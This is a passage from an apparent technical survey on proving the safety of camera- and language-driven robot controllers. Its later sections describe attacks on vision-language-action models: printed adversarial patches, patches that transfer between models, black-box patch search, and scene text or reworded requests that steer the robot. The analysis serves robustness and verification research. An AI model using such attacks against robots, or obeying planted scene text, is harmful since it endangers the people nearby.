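This is encouraging evidence for feedback control, which corrected errors the model did not include. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee that the bucket never leaves the tube. Li and Chou say strict containment would need a wider tube that allows for sensor noise. The evidence also comes from only one run with one bucket.

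In a simulation of a box, Li and Chou also smoothed the box's shape, because its corners make the direction of contact forces change abruptly. This brought the box within 9 millimetres of its goal, but its path left the predicted tube because the calculation did not include the error from smoothing the shape. Without this smoothing, the path stayed inside the tube, but the box ended up further from the goal than it had started. Li and Chou report that the error amounts to a small constant offset. Such an offset may be harmless in the middle of a table, but not when the box is a few millimetres from the edge.

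Manganaris and colleagues find that reachability methods, which track sets of states through a neural controller, need highly accurate, deterministic models, and that most successes have been in small simulations of drones, simplified cars and similar systems. Madabushi's team and Li and Chou verified controllers that are short feedback formulas, far simpler than a VLA model, so the difficulty of verifying them comes almost entirely from the physics.

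### People in the loop

Maria's body obeys Newton's laws, but nobody has an equation for where she will decide to go. A proof can assume only a limit on her speed, as the stopping-distance calculation does. At 1.6 metres per second, she could be anywhere within a circle of 8 square metres after one second, which is most of a small kitchen. If she is predicted to stay within 30 degrees of her current direction, the area shrinks to 1.3 square metres and the robot has far more room to work. However, the proof then no longer covers her if she does something unpredicted, such as turning round because the kettle has boiled.

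A compromise is to attach probabilities to a person's possible movements. Manganaris and colleagues describe work by Bansal's group that computed probabilistic reachable sets for people and used these sets to steer a real robot safely around them. Such a guarantee weakens over many predictions. If each prediction has a 99% probability of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 in a row are all right is only 37%. Real errors tend to cluster, since unusual behavior often lasts for several seconds.

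People also react to the robot. In the simulations by Parma and colleagues, the simulated person replayed recorded movements, so they could not respond to the arm by stepping back or reaching past it. A model fitted to people near a slow, cautious robot may become inaccurate when engineers use that model to make the robot faster.

Handing Maria the tea involves uncertainty about both her behavior and the contact. The robot holds the cup first, then they both hold it, then only Maria does. In the worst-case calculation of Borquez and colleagues, the disturbance can be chosen with knowledge of each command. If Maria's actions were treated as part of that disturbance, the worst case would be that she drops the cup as soon as the robot lets go. No command could prevent this, so a robot that had to guarantee no spill could never open its gripper.

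Engineers therefore have to assume some cooperation, for example that anyone who pulls on the cup with at least 3 newtons for half a second has a firm hold. They could measure how often this is true. It might usually be true for Maria but not for her three-year-old, who can pull hard on a cup without being able to hold it level.

### When a rough bound is enough

A defender of premise 1 can reply that many proofs don't need to predict contact in detail. If a gripper's motor cannot press harder than 15 newtons, the gripper cannot squeeze a finger harder than that, whether the finger is wet, dry, soft or sliding. The same upper limit applies to all 6,561 combinations of contacts, so the proof doesn't need to list them.

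Energy gives similar limits. Friction between a cup and a counter can only remove energy. If a robot pushes a resting cup of 0.4 kilograms with at most 5 newtons over 10 centimetres, it supplies at most half a joule, so the cup's speed cannot exceed about 1.6 metres per second, whatever the friction. This limit applies only while the cup stays on the counter, because a fall of 90 centimetres would add another 3.5 joules.

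Even a limit on force depends on the arm's posture and where it makes contact. A joint whose torque is limited to 20 newton metres can exert up to 40 newtons at a distance of half a metre. When an arm is almost straight and pushes along its own length, the line of force may pass within 2 centimetres of every joint, and the same torque limit allows 1,000 newtons. Engineers have to exclude such postures or calculate the limit for each one, and they have to treat collisions separately because a moving arm also carries momentum. They can do this without knowing any coefficient of friction.

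Rough bounds work when less force, speed or energy is always safer. They can show that an arm won't crush someone's hand, provided the limit is low enough for the part of the body at risk. But some tasks, such as holding a mug of hot tea, also require a minimum force. A gripper limited to 15 newtons satisfies any higher limit, but it will drop a wet mug that takes 24.5 newtons to grip.

Engineers can sometimes remove an uncertain quantity from the specification by changing the object rather than the proof. A handle that hooks over the gripper holds the cup up without relying on friction, and a sealed lid keeps a dropped cup from scalding anyone. Either change works only if the robot picks up the right cup.

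## Camera images as inputs to a proof

The tea robot uses cameras to find the cup it has to pick up. Premise 3 of the argument from physics is that trusted sensors can measure the quantities that decide whether a situation is safe. A laser scanner measures distance directly, but a camera records only colours, so a neural network has to work out from them where the cup, the counter and Maria are. A proof about the robot therefore has to specify which images its cameras might deliver.

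### No formula for a kitchen

In the two-function model of a closed loop, o = h(x, w) gives the observation for each state x and disturbance w. For most controllers in ARCH-COMP, h returns the state itself. For a camera, h must map the position of everything in view, the light, the materials and the lens to hundreds of thousands of colour values, and nobody can write down that function for a kitchen.

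Camera images make even the specification hard to write. The tea robot's speed limit near people takes one line to state in distances and speeds. To state it in pixels, the engineer has to define the set of all images in which a person is within half a metre. That set has to cover people in dark coats, people half hidden by the fridge door and people lit from behind, but not the person pictured on the calendar. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives a similar example for driving, where the set would contain every image of a car five metres ahead, whatever the car, the weather and the road. Training a second network to recognise such images doesn't solve the problem, because the specification would then contain that network's mistakes.

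### Small changes to a stored photograph

Many proofs about image networks avoid the question by starting from a photograph. They cover every image whose colour values all lie within ε of the photograph's values:

|o'ᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

This set is easy to write down, and bound propagation can work with it. It covers sensor noise reasonably well, but it poorly describes what happens in a kitchen. If a lamp dims by a fifth, a pixel with the value 200 drops to 160, a change of 40 steps. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are checked against changes of one step. Camera movement can change pixel values even more. In a camera with a 60-degree view and 448 pixels per row, each pixel covers about 2.6 millimetres at a distance of one metre. If the camera moves sideways by that much, the edge of a white cup in front of a dark stove shifts by one pixel, and the values along the edge change by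 perhaps 180 steps.

Raising ε to 40 would include images taken under the dimmer lamp, but it would also include images that no lamp could produce. Suppose the cup has the value 220 and a pale counter behind it has the value 150. Both can reach 185 within the permitted change, so the set contains an image in which the cup has disappeared. No network could find the cup in every image of that set, so the proof would fail for any robot.

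*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) raises the same objection for an aircraft that steers by camera. Earlier researchers had searched for pixel noise that would make the aircraft steer off the runway, but such noise doesn't represent skid marks on the tarmac or changes in lighting.

### An image generator in front of the network

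Katz and colleagues replaced the missing function h with a second neural network. Their aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. A camera on its wing takes a picture, which software shrinks to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a network estimates the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. The steering angle is then

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The team trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator draws a runway from p, θ and two latent variables, which stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The generator and the controller are then joined into one network with four inputs instead of 128, which existing verifiers can handle.

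The team divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle over all values of the latent variables and calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the centre within 16 seconds.

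The proof holds for every image the generator can produce. It holds for a real runway only if the generator can also produce whatever the camera would see there. Katz and colleagues checked this assumption by measuring how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can produce. This check can detect when the generator has missed part of its training data, as one of their generators had, but it can't detect conditions missing from the data. All 10,000 training images show the same 200 metres of one runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to later work. They also cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the edges, but nobody can say which runway conditions correspond to 0.8.

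Ladner and colleagues describe two groups of tasks in VNN-COMP 2026 that come from this line of work. The first uses the taxiing network with its four inputs. The second has five inputs and uses a generator to draw a vehicle at a requested distance. The verifier then checks that another network's estimate of the distance from the image is close to the requested one. Each task in the second group covers only a small range of distances at a single moment, so it establishes nothing about closed-loop behavior.

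### Braking for a stationary vehicle

The vehicle generators are part of an emergency braking problem that Cai and colleagues introduced. A car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and a network takes a 32-by-32-pixel image as input and sets the brakes 20 times a second. The team divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

They could not prove a single cell safe when analysing one step at a time, not even for an almost stationary car nearly 60 metres away, because the method rounded the possible positions outwards to whole cells, each 60 centimetres long, after every step. A car that had crept forward by a millimetre could therefore be counted as in the next cell, then in the one after that, and eventually in the obstacle. Analysing three steps at once reduced the rounding enough to prove 2,669 cells safe.

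*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) settled all the remaining cells. It combined a search for collisions, forward analysis, and backward analysis from the collision. The backward analysis alone decided 3,774 cells. The paper also settled most of the cells in a colour version, with a new generator and a different network for reading the distance.

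| Analysis | Latent variables | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey images | 4, without physical meaning | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, same generator | 4, without physical meaning | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images | 1, the height of the sun | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Known physics explains most of the collisions, which happen because the car starts too close to stop from its initial speed. The benchmark's equations limit braking to 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. Averaged over all starting speeds and distances, even full braking from the first moment fails in about 32% of cases, close to the 35% of cells in which the analysis found a collision. The hard part of the proof was the cells where the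 car could stop, because whether it did depended on the images.

The colour version improves on the earlier generators because its only latent variable is a physical quantity, the sun's height above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. An engineer can therefore state the condition that the result covers. The proof also allows the sun's height to jump between images, which covers more cases than necessary but does no harm. However, the generator doesn't model rain, shadows from passing lorries or dirt on the lens, and each would need its own variable.

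Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, instead remove latent variables altogether. They argue that because the ranges of these variables have no physical meaning, they have to be wide, which makes the verifier consider images that no camera would produce. Their generator draws one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state. In four control problems, the computed safety margins were between 1.9 and 69 times tighter than with a conventional generator. However, the proof covers only one appearance of the scene. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation that makes cameras hard to verify. This objection is decisive for a kitchen with a window, where the scene's appearance changes with the daylight.

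No theorem connects any of these generators to a real camera. One could try to connect them by measuring how far the generated images are from real ones and proving that the controller tolerates the difference. The colour generator is more faithful than its predecessors, but its typical error on frames it had not seen in training is about 30 of 255 colour steps, or 30 times the change that the vision-transformer tasks allow. Those frames came from a driving simulator, so the difference between the simulator and a real road would add to this error.

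Computing time is the other obstacle. The grey version took 1,043 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, for a system with two state variables and images of 1,024 pixels. Dividing the tea robot's roughly twenty state variables equally finely would give 10⁴⁰ cells, even without adding Maria and the cup. The type of network also matters. With a limit of 10 processor-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe when a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters estimated the distance, but only 10 when an attention network of 1.73 million parameters did. Attention is also the main mechanism in a VLA model's backbone. The attention network was, however, more than twice as accurate as the convolutional one.

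### Calculating the picture from geometry

Some objects are simple enough that engineers can calculate how they look instead of training a generator. In a pinhole camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, a point at a sideways distance X and a depth Z appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image. Suppose f is 400 and a 10-centimetre-wide marker, stuck to the counter and facing the camera, appears 40 pixels wide, give or take one. The marker must then be between 40/41 and 40/39 metres away, or about 0.98 to 1.03 metres, and this guarantee doesn't depend on a neural network.

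In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) extend this reasoning to a camera whose position and angle can vary within given limits. They divide the possible positions and angles into boxes. For each box, they calculate in advance every pixel that a known flat object, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, could light up. When a real image arrives, they discard each box that is inconsistent with it and use the object's corners to narrow down the rest. The true position must lie in what remains, provided that no more than a stated number of pixels are wrong. They tested the method on real images from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness and is good at detecting edges.

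*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses the same geometry to build an image generator whose weights come from the camera's focal length and the object's shape. A network trained on the generated images then estimates position with a guaranteed limit on the error. The method also works when other objects are in view, but its conditions are strict: the camera must see the whole object, the number of wrong pixels must stay within a limit, and views from clearly different positions must look different. A plain square marker looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so the guarantee can't cover both orientations.

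Premise 3 holds for flat objects of known shape, under conditions that engineers can state and partly check. They could put markers on the counter, the hob and the charging station, which would let the tea robot locate itself to within a few centimetres. These conditions don't cover Maria, who is not flat and has no fixed shape.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest value that each colour in each pixel can take when the camera may be anywhere in a continuous range of positions and angles. It does this for whole scenes represented by Gaussian splats, which are large numbers of coloured, partly transparent blobs that software fits to ordinary photographs. The calculation has to account for which blobs are in front. If a red, a green and a blue blob might each be in front, a careless calculation adds up all three colours and gives white as a possible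 colour for the pixel. *Abstract Rendering* avoids this error by working out for each pair of blobs whether one hides the other. It handles scenes of up to 750,000 blobs.

This is far closer to a kitchen than an 8-by-16-pixel runway is. But the calculation covers images of the fitted model, so someone has to guarantee that the model matches the room, and a family kitchen changes whenever somebody puts down a shopping bag. The verifier then also has to pass the image ranges through the robot's network. In the example with the 60-degree camera, a 10-centimetre sideways movement shifts a cup one metre away by about 39 pixels. Every pixel in a strip that wide on either side might show the cup or the counter. If the verifier keeps only the range of each pixel, it has to allow for images in which the two alternate in stripes. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the movement into many short ones,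 but they then need many more proofs.

### Assuming a limit on the error

A third approach leaves images out of the proof. The network's job is to estimate the state, so engineers can treat it as a measuring instrument with an error e and write

x̂ = x + e, with |e| ≤ ē

where x̂ is the estimate and ē the largest error in each quantity. Lin and colleagues build this into Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The controller π is now fixed, so the calculation no longer looks for the best command. It looks for the most harmful combination of disturbance and error at every moment:

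min over w and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), w)

If V stays positive, no sequence of errors within the limits can cause a violation, regardless of how large the network is or what its images look like. For the taxiing aircraft, which has three state variables, each calculation took at most two seconds on a grid of about a million points.

The proof depends on the error limit ē, which Lin and colleagues set to cover a given share of the network's errors on test images from the simulator. They proved the aircraft safe from its starting position with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% the proof failed, but it succeeded again when they changed the two constants in the steering formula. Such results show a designer how accurate the network has to be and which controller tolerates the most error.

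These results don't prove how the aircraft itself will behave, because the proof covers only errors within a limit measured in a simulator. If 0.32% of images produce a larger error and the errors are independent, about 6% of runs with 20 images contain at least one. A single large error may do no harm. The simulator limit is also weak evidence of how large the errors would be on a runway with snow on it.

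Testing cannot replace the reachability calculation. In a second example, a rover steered around obstacles in the dark while the error in its estimated position grew by up to 10 centimetres per second. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each point of a grid, but still missed many of the unsafe starting states that the calculation found. A collision may require the errors to push in the same direction for several seconds, which rarely happens when they are drawn at random. The team also used the calculation to decide when the rover had to switch on its headlights, which reset the error.

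For the tea robot, the method fits the formula for separation distance, which already contains a term for the error in a person's measured position. If a network is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, the robot keeps 10 centimetres further away. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always choose limits large enough to contain every error, though larger limits make the robot more cautious. This works when a network places Maria slightly too far to the left. When a network fails to notice her, it gives no position for her, so there is no error to measure in centimetres. A limit that allowed for this would have to cover an unseen person standing anywhere in the kitchen, so the robot could never move.

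### Printed patches and altered road signs

The images discussed so far were not chosen to make the network fail. An attacker looks for images that do, and adversarial examples show that these are easy to find when the attacker can alter every pixel. Someone attacking a robot usually has to change the scene instead. Those changes must still work after passing through a printer, the air, a lens and a sensor, and while the robot moves. In the early years of this research, it seemed possible that these physical constraints would protect cameras.

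The first experiments gave conflicting results on whether adversarial images still work when seen through a camera. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled an image classifier. The following year Jiajun Lu and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from various distances and angles. A detector recognised most of them correctly, and the team suggested that such signs pose little threat to a moving car, since it sees each sign from many positions.

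Attackers then included the movement in their calculations. In work published in 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues chose a change δ to maximise

the average, over transformations t, of log P(target | t(o + δ))

where t stands for random changes in distance, angle, lighting and camera noise, and P is the probability that the classifier gives to the answer the attacker wants. A change that scores well works from most positions by design. The team 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from nearly every side. Also in 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues at Google used the same idea to design a round sticker that made a classifier see a toaster when the sticker lay next to a banana. The sticker worked in many scenes, so an attacker didn't need to know in advance what else the camera would see.

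Kevin Eykholt and colleagues later made a classifier label a real stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few black and white rectangles on it. The attack succeeded in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. In 2019 Simen Thys and colleagues showed that a widely used detector could miss a person holding a printed square of cardboard in front of their body. This is the most serious of the early results for premise 3, because no error limit ē can cover a person the detector misses.

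These networks are old and small by current standards, and a sticker designed for one network often fails on another. The experiments still show how much physics limits an attacker, who cannot adjust single pixels and can use only certain places, sizes and printable colours. But the attacker can change the pixels within a sticker as much as the ink allows, far beyond the small ε that most proofs assume. Even with these limits, a 10-centimetre sticker made of one-centimetre squares in eight colours has 8¹⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 10⁹⁰. To cover them, a proof would need a model of how each one looks from every angle and in every light, which is the image specification problem again. VLA models also have this weakness, along with others that come from their use of language.

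### Defences that come with a proof

A proof doesn't have to describe what the sticker looks like if it relies only on the sticker's size. Certified patch defences assume that the attacker controls one region of the image, up to a stated area, and can put anything there.

PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal published in 2022, runs a classifier on several copies of an image, each with a blank mask in a different place. The places are chosen so that wherever a patch of the assumed size is, at least one mask hides it completely. If the classifier gives the same answer for every copy, PatchCleanser returns that answer, since at least one copy had the patch hidden. If the answers differ, it takes each copy that produced a minority answer and adds a second mask in each place in turn. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns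 it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

The guarantee for a given image requires checking in advance that the classifier answers correctly on the clean image under every pair of masks. If it does, and somebody then adds a patch, the mask that hides the patch produces the correct answer under every second mask, so the method always keeps a correct minority answer. It rejects any wrong minority answer, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct answer. The result is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like. The proof does not depend on the classifier's internals, so it would work the same way for a network with billions of parameters.

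On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. It could guarantee the correct answer for 62.1% of images against any square patch covering 2% of the image. These are strong results for a guarantee against arbitrary patches, but more than a third of the images have no guarantee. The defence also needs many passes through the classifier. With a six-by-six grid of masks, an undisturbed image takes 36 passes, and checking every pair of masks takes another 630. A robot whose model needs most of the available time for a single pass could not run this defence.

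The method can be extended to object detectors if engineers accept a weaker guarantee. ObjectSeeker, from Xiang and colleagues, masks large parts of the image in turn and keeps the objects it finds in any of the masked versions. If the detector finds a person when a mask covers the patch, the patch can't hide that person, but it can still make the detector report people who aren't there. For a robot that stops near people, a false detection is safer than a missed person, though an attacker could use false detections to keep the robot from ever finishing its task.

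All such guarantees depend on how much of the image the patch covers, which changes as the robot moves. Two percent of a 448-by-448-pixel image is a square of about 63 pixels. With the 60-degree camera, a 16-centimetre sticker on the fridge fills that square from a metre away. It fills 8% of the image from half a metre, and nearly half when a camera on the robot's wrist passes at 20 centimetres. To certify the robot, an engineer has to limit how close its cameras come to any surface where somebody could put a sticker, including the cup.

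## Instructions, written text and adversarial patches in vision-language-action models

A sticker on the fridge or dirt on a lens can change the tea robot's camera images, but geometry and light still limit which images are possible. Physics does not limit the set L of instructions, and a proof has to hold for all of them.

### Why sentences resist the usual specification

Verifiers cope with the 10^1,450,000 possible images from one camera by computing with ranges of colour values. Words don't form such ranges, because no word lies a tenth of the way from "cup" to "kettle". This is a bigger obstacle than the number of instructions, since a vocabulary of 2,000 everyday words gives only about 10³³ ten-word sequences.

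Counting the words that differ between two instructions would be an unreliable alternative, because it can understate or overstate the difference in meaning. "Put the cup on the hob" and "Put the cup by the hob" differ by one word, but only the second is sensible when the hob is hot. "Give Maria the tea, not the bleach" contains the same words as "Give Maria the bleach, not the tea". "Could you fetch her a brew?" means the same as "Bring Maria a cup of hot tea", but the only word they share is "a".

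The specification needs a set M(ℓ) of all instructions that mean the same as ℓ, so that it can require

for every ℓ′ in M(ℓ), the robot does what ℓ asks

A limit on the change in each colour value defines a set of images, though a poor one, but no formula defines M(ℓ), partly because meaning depends on the scene. "Pass me the bottle" is clear if there is one bottle on the counter and ambiguous if there are two. Watts and Cui (2026) met this problem in *Rephrase Before You Act* when they searched for rewordings that change a robot's performance. For one of their two models, they found 23 sets of instructions with significant differences, then removed eight by hand because a phrase could refer to more than one object in view.

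An engineer could avoid the problem by accepting only a fixed list of commands. If the tea robot understands twenty, L has twenty members and a proof can cover them one at a time. But this restriction removes much of the reason for using a foundation model. As a compromise, people could speak freely while a second language model translates each request into one of the twenty commands. The proof would then cover everything after the translation, but the robot could still scald someone by correctly carrying out a mistranslated request.

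### What certification for language covers

VNN-COMP 2026, the competition for neural network verifiers, includes one small language benchmark, safeNLP. Ladner and colleagues describe how its designers turn sentences into ranges. The designers take a sentence, such as one asking a chatbot whether it is human, and produce variants with the same meaning by altering letters, replacing words and having a language model rewrite the whole sentence. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, converts each variant into a list of numbers. The verifier then has to prove that a classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the lists.

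The benchmark has two such classifiers, one for questions about being human and one for medical queries. Each has 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters, so π0.7's backbone is about a million times larger. The competition used 1,080 boxes and allowed 20 seconds for each.

The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT. The box may exclude a paraphrase that the designers didn't think of, or include a sentence with another meaning. A box in 30 dimensions also has about a billion corners, so most of it is far from any sentence that anyone tried. The guarantee is correct for lists of numbers, but their connection to meaning has been checked only on sample sentences.

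The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems. For example, a classifier might flag any request that involves hot liquid and make the tea robot ask for confirmation. This would be useful, but the VLA model would still have to interpret the request.

### How meaning reaches the motors

A VLA model's backbone processes images and words together, as Li and colleagues describe, so the user's words, writing in the camera images and the appearance of objects can all influence the robot through their meaning.

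A user's words are supposed to influence a vision-language-action model, but people can misuse a robot by wording a harmful request so that the model carries it out.

Writing in the scene is harder to deal with. Many VLA models use image encoders trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP, an early encoder of this type, classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. An engineer can't simply require the robot to ignore writing, because a label that reads "bleach" should affect what it pours into a cup, and a note on the kettle saying "Broken, do not use" should stop it from boiling water. But a child's drawing that says "Put everything in the oven" should have no effect. The specification would have to state whose writing counts as an instruction, whose as information and whose as neither. Researchers have published far more measurements of reworded instructions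 and printed patterns than of readable commands like these, so it is hard to judge how often a sign would override the spoken instruction.

A robot also relies on an object's appearance to identify it. If a cup looks like a flowerpot, the robot may leave it on the counter and fetch something else, even though the instruction and the room are ordinary.

### Rewording a familiar task

In simulation, small changes of wording can determine whether a robot succeeds. Watts and Cui found that the VLA model π0.5 turned on a stove in all 50 trials when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in only one of 50 when it was "switch on the hot plate". "Fire up the stove" worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. For the older model π0, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points. They compared 426 pairs of instructions for π0.5 without correcting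 for the number of comparisons, so chance alone would make about 21 of the differences look significant, but a difference between 50 successes and one is far too large to be chance.

As a partial remedy, they had a large language model write ten to twenty rules based on which phrasings worked, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". A second model then used the rules to rewrite each instruction before the robot started. On tasks from π0.5's final round of training, this raised the success rate from 93.6% to 97.8%. But some effects don't follow any fixed rule. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success rate by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

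Other models have the same weakness. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models that complete 97 to 99% of a set of tasks with the standard instructions complete only 46 to 76% with paraphrases. The best of the larger models, with 4.7 billion parameters, fell from 98.8% to 76.0%. CoBoVLA, which has only 0.25 billion parameters and uses discrete codes to separate language from action, fell from 91.4% to 81.1%. However, its result with paraphrases is based on one attempt per paraphrase, while the earlier results average five. The design could be useful for verification because a proof can cover a finite list of codes one by one, although it would not cover the step from a sentence to its code.

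*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares runs with an original instruction and a paraphrase under otherwise identical conditions. Replacing a single internal feature removed 96.8% of the difference between the robot's actions and raised success from 60% to 96%. The backbone had preserved the right task, but the part of the model that produces the actions had mishandled it. Proving that the backbone represents two instructions the same way would therefore not prove that the robot responds to both in the same way.

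### Models that ignore the instruction

A model can also withstand rewording because it ignores language. *LangForce* (2026) tests this with a policy that receives the images but not the instruction. On three of the four task sets in the LIBERO simulator, it succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of attempts, not far from the full model's 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0%. Each scene in these sets has only one task, so the policy can infer the task from the images. In the fourth set, where one scene fits several tasks, the policy without language succeeded in 9.8% of attempts and the full model in 97.4%.

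Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, reached a similar conclusion about several leading VLA models. They varied seven things, including the layout of objects, the camera position, the lighting and the instruction. Rewording the instruction seemed to have little effect on the models, and further experiments showed that they tended to ignore it completely. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that paraphrases lowered the success of ACT, a smaller policy, by less than 1%, and suggested that ACT doesn't use the language input. π0.5's success fell far more, and it did worse the further the wording was from its training data.

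Watts and Cui's results suggest that the same model can be sensitive to an instruction's wording on some tasks and not on others. Convoluted instructions cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its final round of training. On other tasks, success went from 52% to 48%, which is within the noise. The model seems to respond to language only where it was trained to.

For safety, ignoring the instruction is worse than misunderstanding an unusual phrase. A robot that fetches the tea whenever it sees a cup will pass any paraphrase test, but it will also fetch the tea when Maria says "Leave it, it's too hot". The specification must therefore also require that instructions with different meanings lead to different behaviour. M(ℓ) can be too large as well as too small, because a set that is too large would require the robot to treat "bring it" and "leave it" alike.

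### Changed scenes and harmless distractions

Changes to the scene reduce task completion about as much as changes to the wording. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark from November, reports results for each separately. The table shows the average share of tasks that four of the tested models completed in simulation.

| Model | Nothing changed | Images changed | Instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
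| π0.5 | 97.0% | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 47.6% | 45.4% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 31.2% | 46.0% |

Changing the instructions reduced performance more than changing the images in five of the seven models with separate results for each. A model may handle one kind of change much better than another. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Cosmos Policy ranked second for robustness to general disturbances but fifth for paraphrased instructions. A buyer can't tell from a single robustness score which kind of change it reflects.

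A picture can make a robot fail more often even if nobody designed it to. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, placed an ordinary picture in view of OpenVLA in simulation, and its failure rate rose from 23.5% to 39.5%. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, put a square with a random pattern near the object the robot had to handle, and π0's success rate fell from 93% to 76%. A child's drawing on the counter might have a similar effect. Both pictures served as controls for adversarial patches, so the results also show how much of a patch's effect comes from having any unfamiliar picture in view.

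### A printed patch in front of a real arm

Adversarial patches, which change a classifier's label, disturb a whole sequence of movements in a VLA model. The best numerical evidence from a real robot is in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The attacker has partial access to the model and sees only the beginning of a task. The researchers printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it facing the camera above an industrial arm that ran OpenVLA.

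The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials without the patch, but in only 12% with it. Success at a second task, moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another, fell from 58% to 8%. These differences are too large to attribute to chance, but the team did not repeat the trials with an ordinary printed picture. Judging by the simulated controls, such a picture might have caused some of the failures, though probably not most.

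Blurring or compressing the camera images to disrupt the adversarial pattern made little difference in simulation. Wang and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 81% with neither defence, 80% with blurring and 79% with compression.

The size of the patch matters more. In one of Han and colleagues' simulated tests, where the attacker had full access to the model, patches covering 1% of the image or less had a modest effect, but at 2% the failure rate was 77%. PatchCleanser's guarantee for image classifiers covers patches of this size, but it depends on masked copies of an image producing the same answer. Vision-language-action models produce action chunks, and two chunks are almost never identical. An engineer would have to define how similar the chunks must be and prove that every chunk within that tolerance is safe.

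### Patches that work on unseen models

In 2025, the evidence was mixed on whether keeping a robot's model secret protects it from adversarial patches. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) prepared a patch using only OpenVLA and tested it in simulation on models that they treated as unknown. The patch cut the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT, a close relative of OpenVLA, from 98% to 6%. It cut the success rate of π0, which has a different architecture and different training data, only from 92% to between 84% and 86%. A real robot also failed every attempt with the patch in view, but there were only a few attempts across three tasks.

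Later results from Liu and colleagues make secrecy look like a much weaker protection. Patches they prepared on FastWAM, a world action model, reduced π0's success rate to between 24% and 26%. When they adapted Lu and colleagues' method to FastWAM and placed that patch close to the object, π0's success rate fell to 49%. π0's earlier resistance was probably due in good part to which model the patch was prepared on and where it was placed.

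In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues also moved the same patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. The robot completed the task in only 17 of 600 attempts. In about nine out of ten failures, it handled the first object correctly but failed with the second. An attacker can therefore choose which part of the task fails by moving the same patch.

Han and colleagues studied an attacker who can send images and instructions to the robot's own model and see the resulting actions, but can't see inside the model. Their patches look like natural pictures, so a person might not notice them. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 86% of attempts, and π0-FAST, a relative of π0, failed in all of them. Each patch took about 205,000 queries. The operator of a remotely hosted model could detect and block that many queries, but no operator can do so for an openly released model, because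 anyone can run a copy.

The table compares success rates in these studies. "None" means the attacker had no access to the tested model and prepared the patch using a different model.

| Study | Access to tested model | Model | Setting | No patch | Ordinary patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Partial | OpenVLA | Real arm, two tasks | 72%, 58% | Not tested | 12%, 8% |
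| Lu and colleagues | None | OpenVLA-OFT | Simulation | 98% | Not reported | 6% |
| Lu and colleagues | None | π0 | Simulation | 92% | Not reported | 84–86% |
| Liu and colleagues | None | OpenVLA-OFT | Simulation | 96% | 88% | 49–50% |
| Liu and colleagues | None | π0 | Simulation | 93% | 76% | 24–26% |
| Han and colleagues | Actions only | OpenVLA | Simulation | 77% | 61% | 14–21% |
| Han and colleagues | Actions only | π0-FAST | Simulation | 86% | 79% | 0% |

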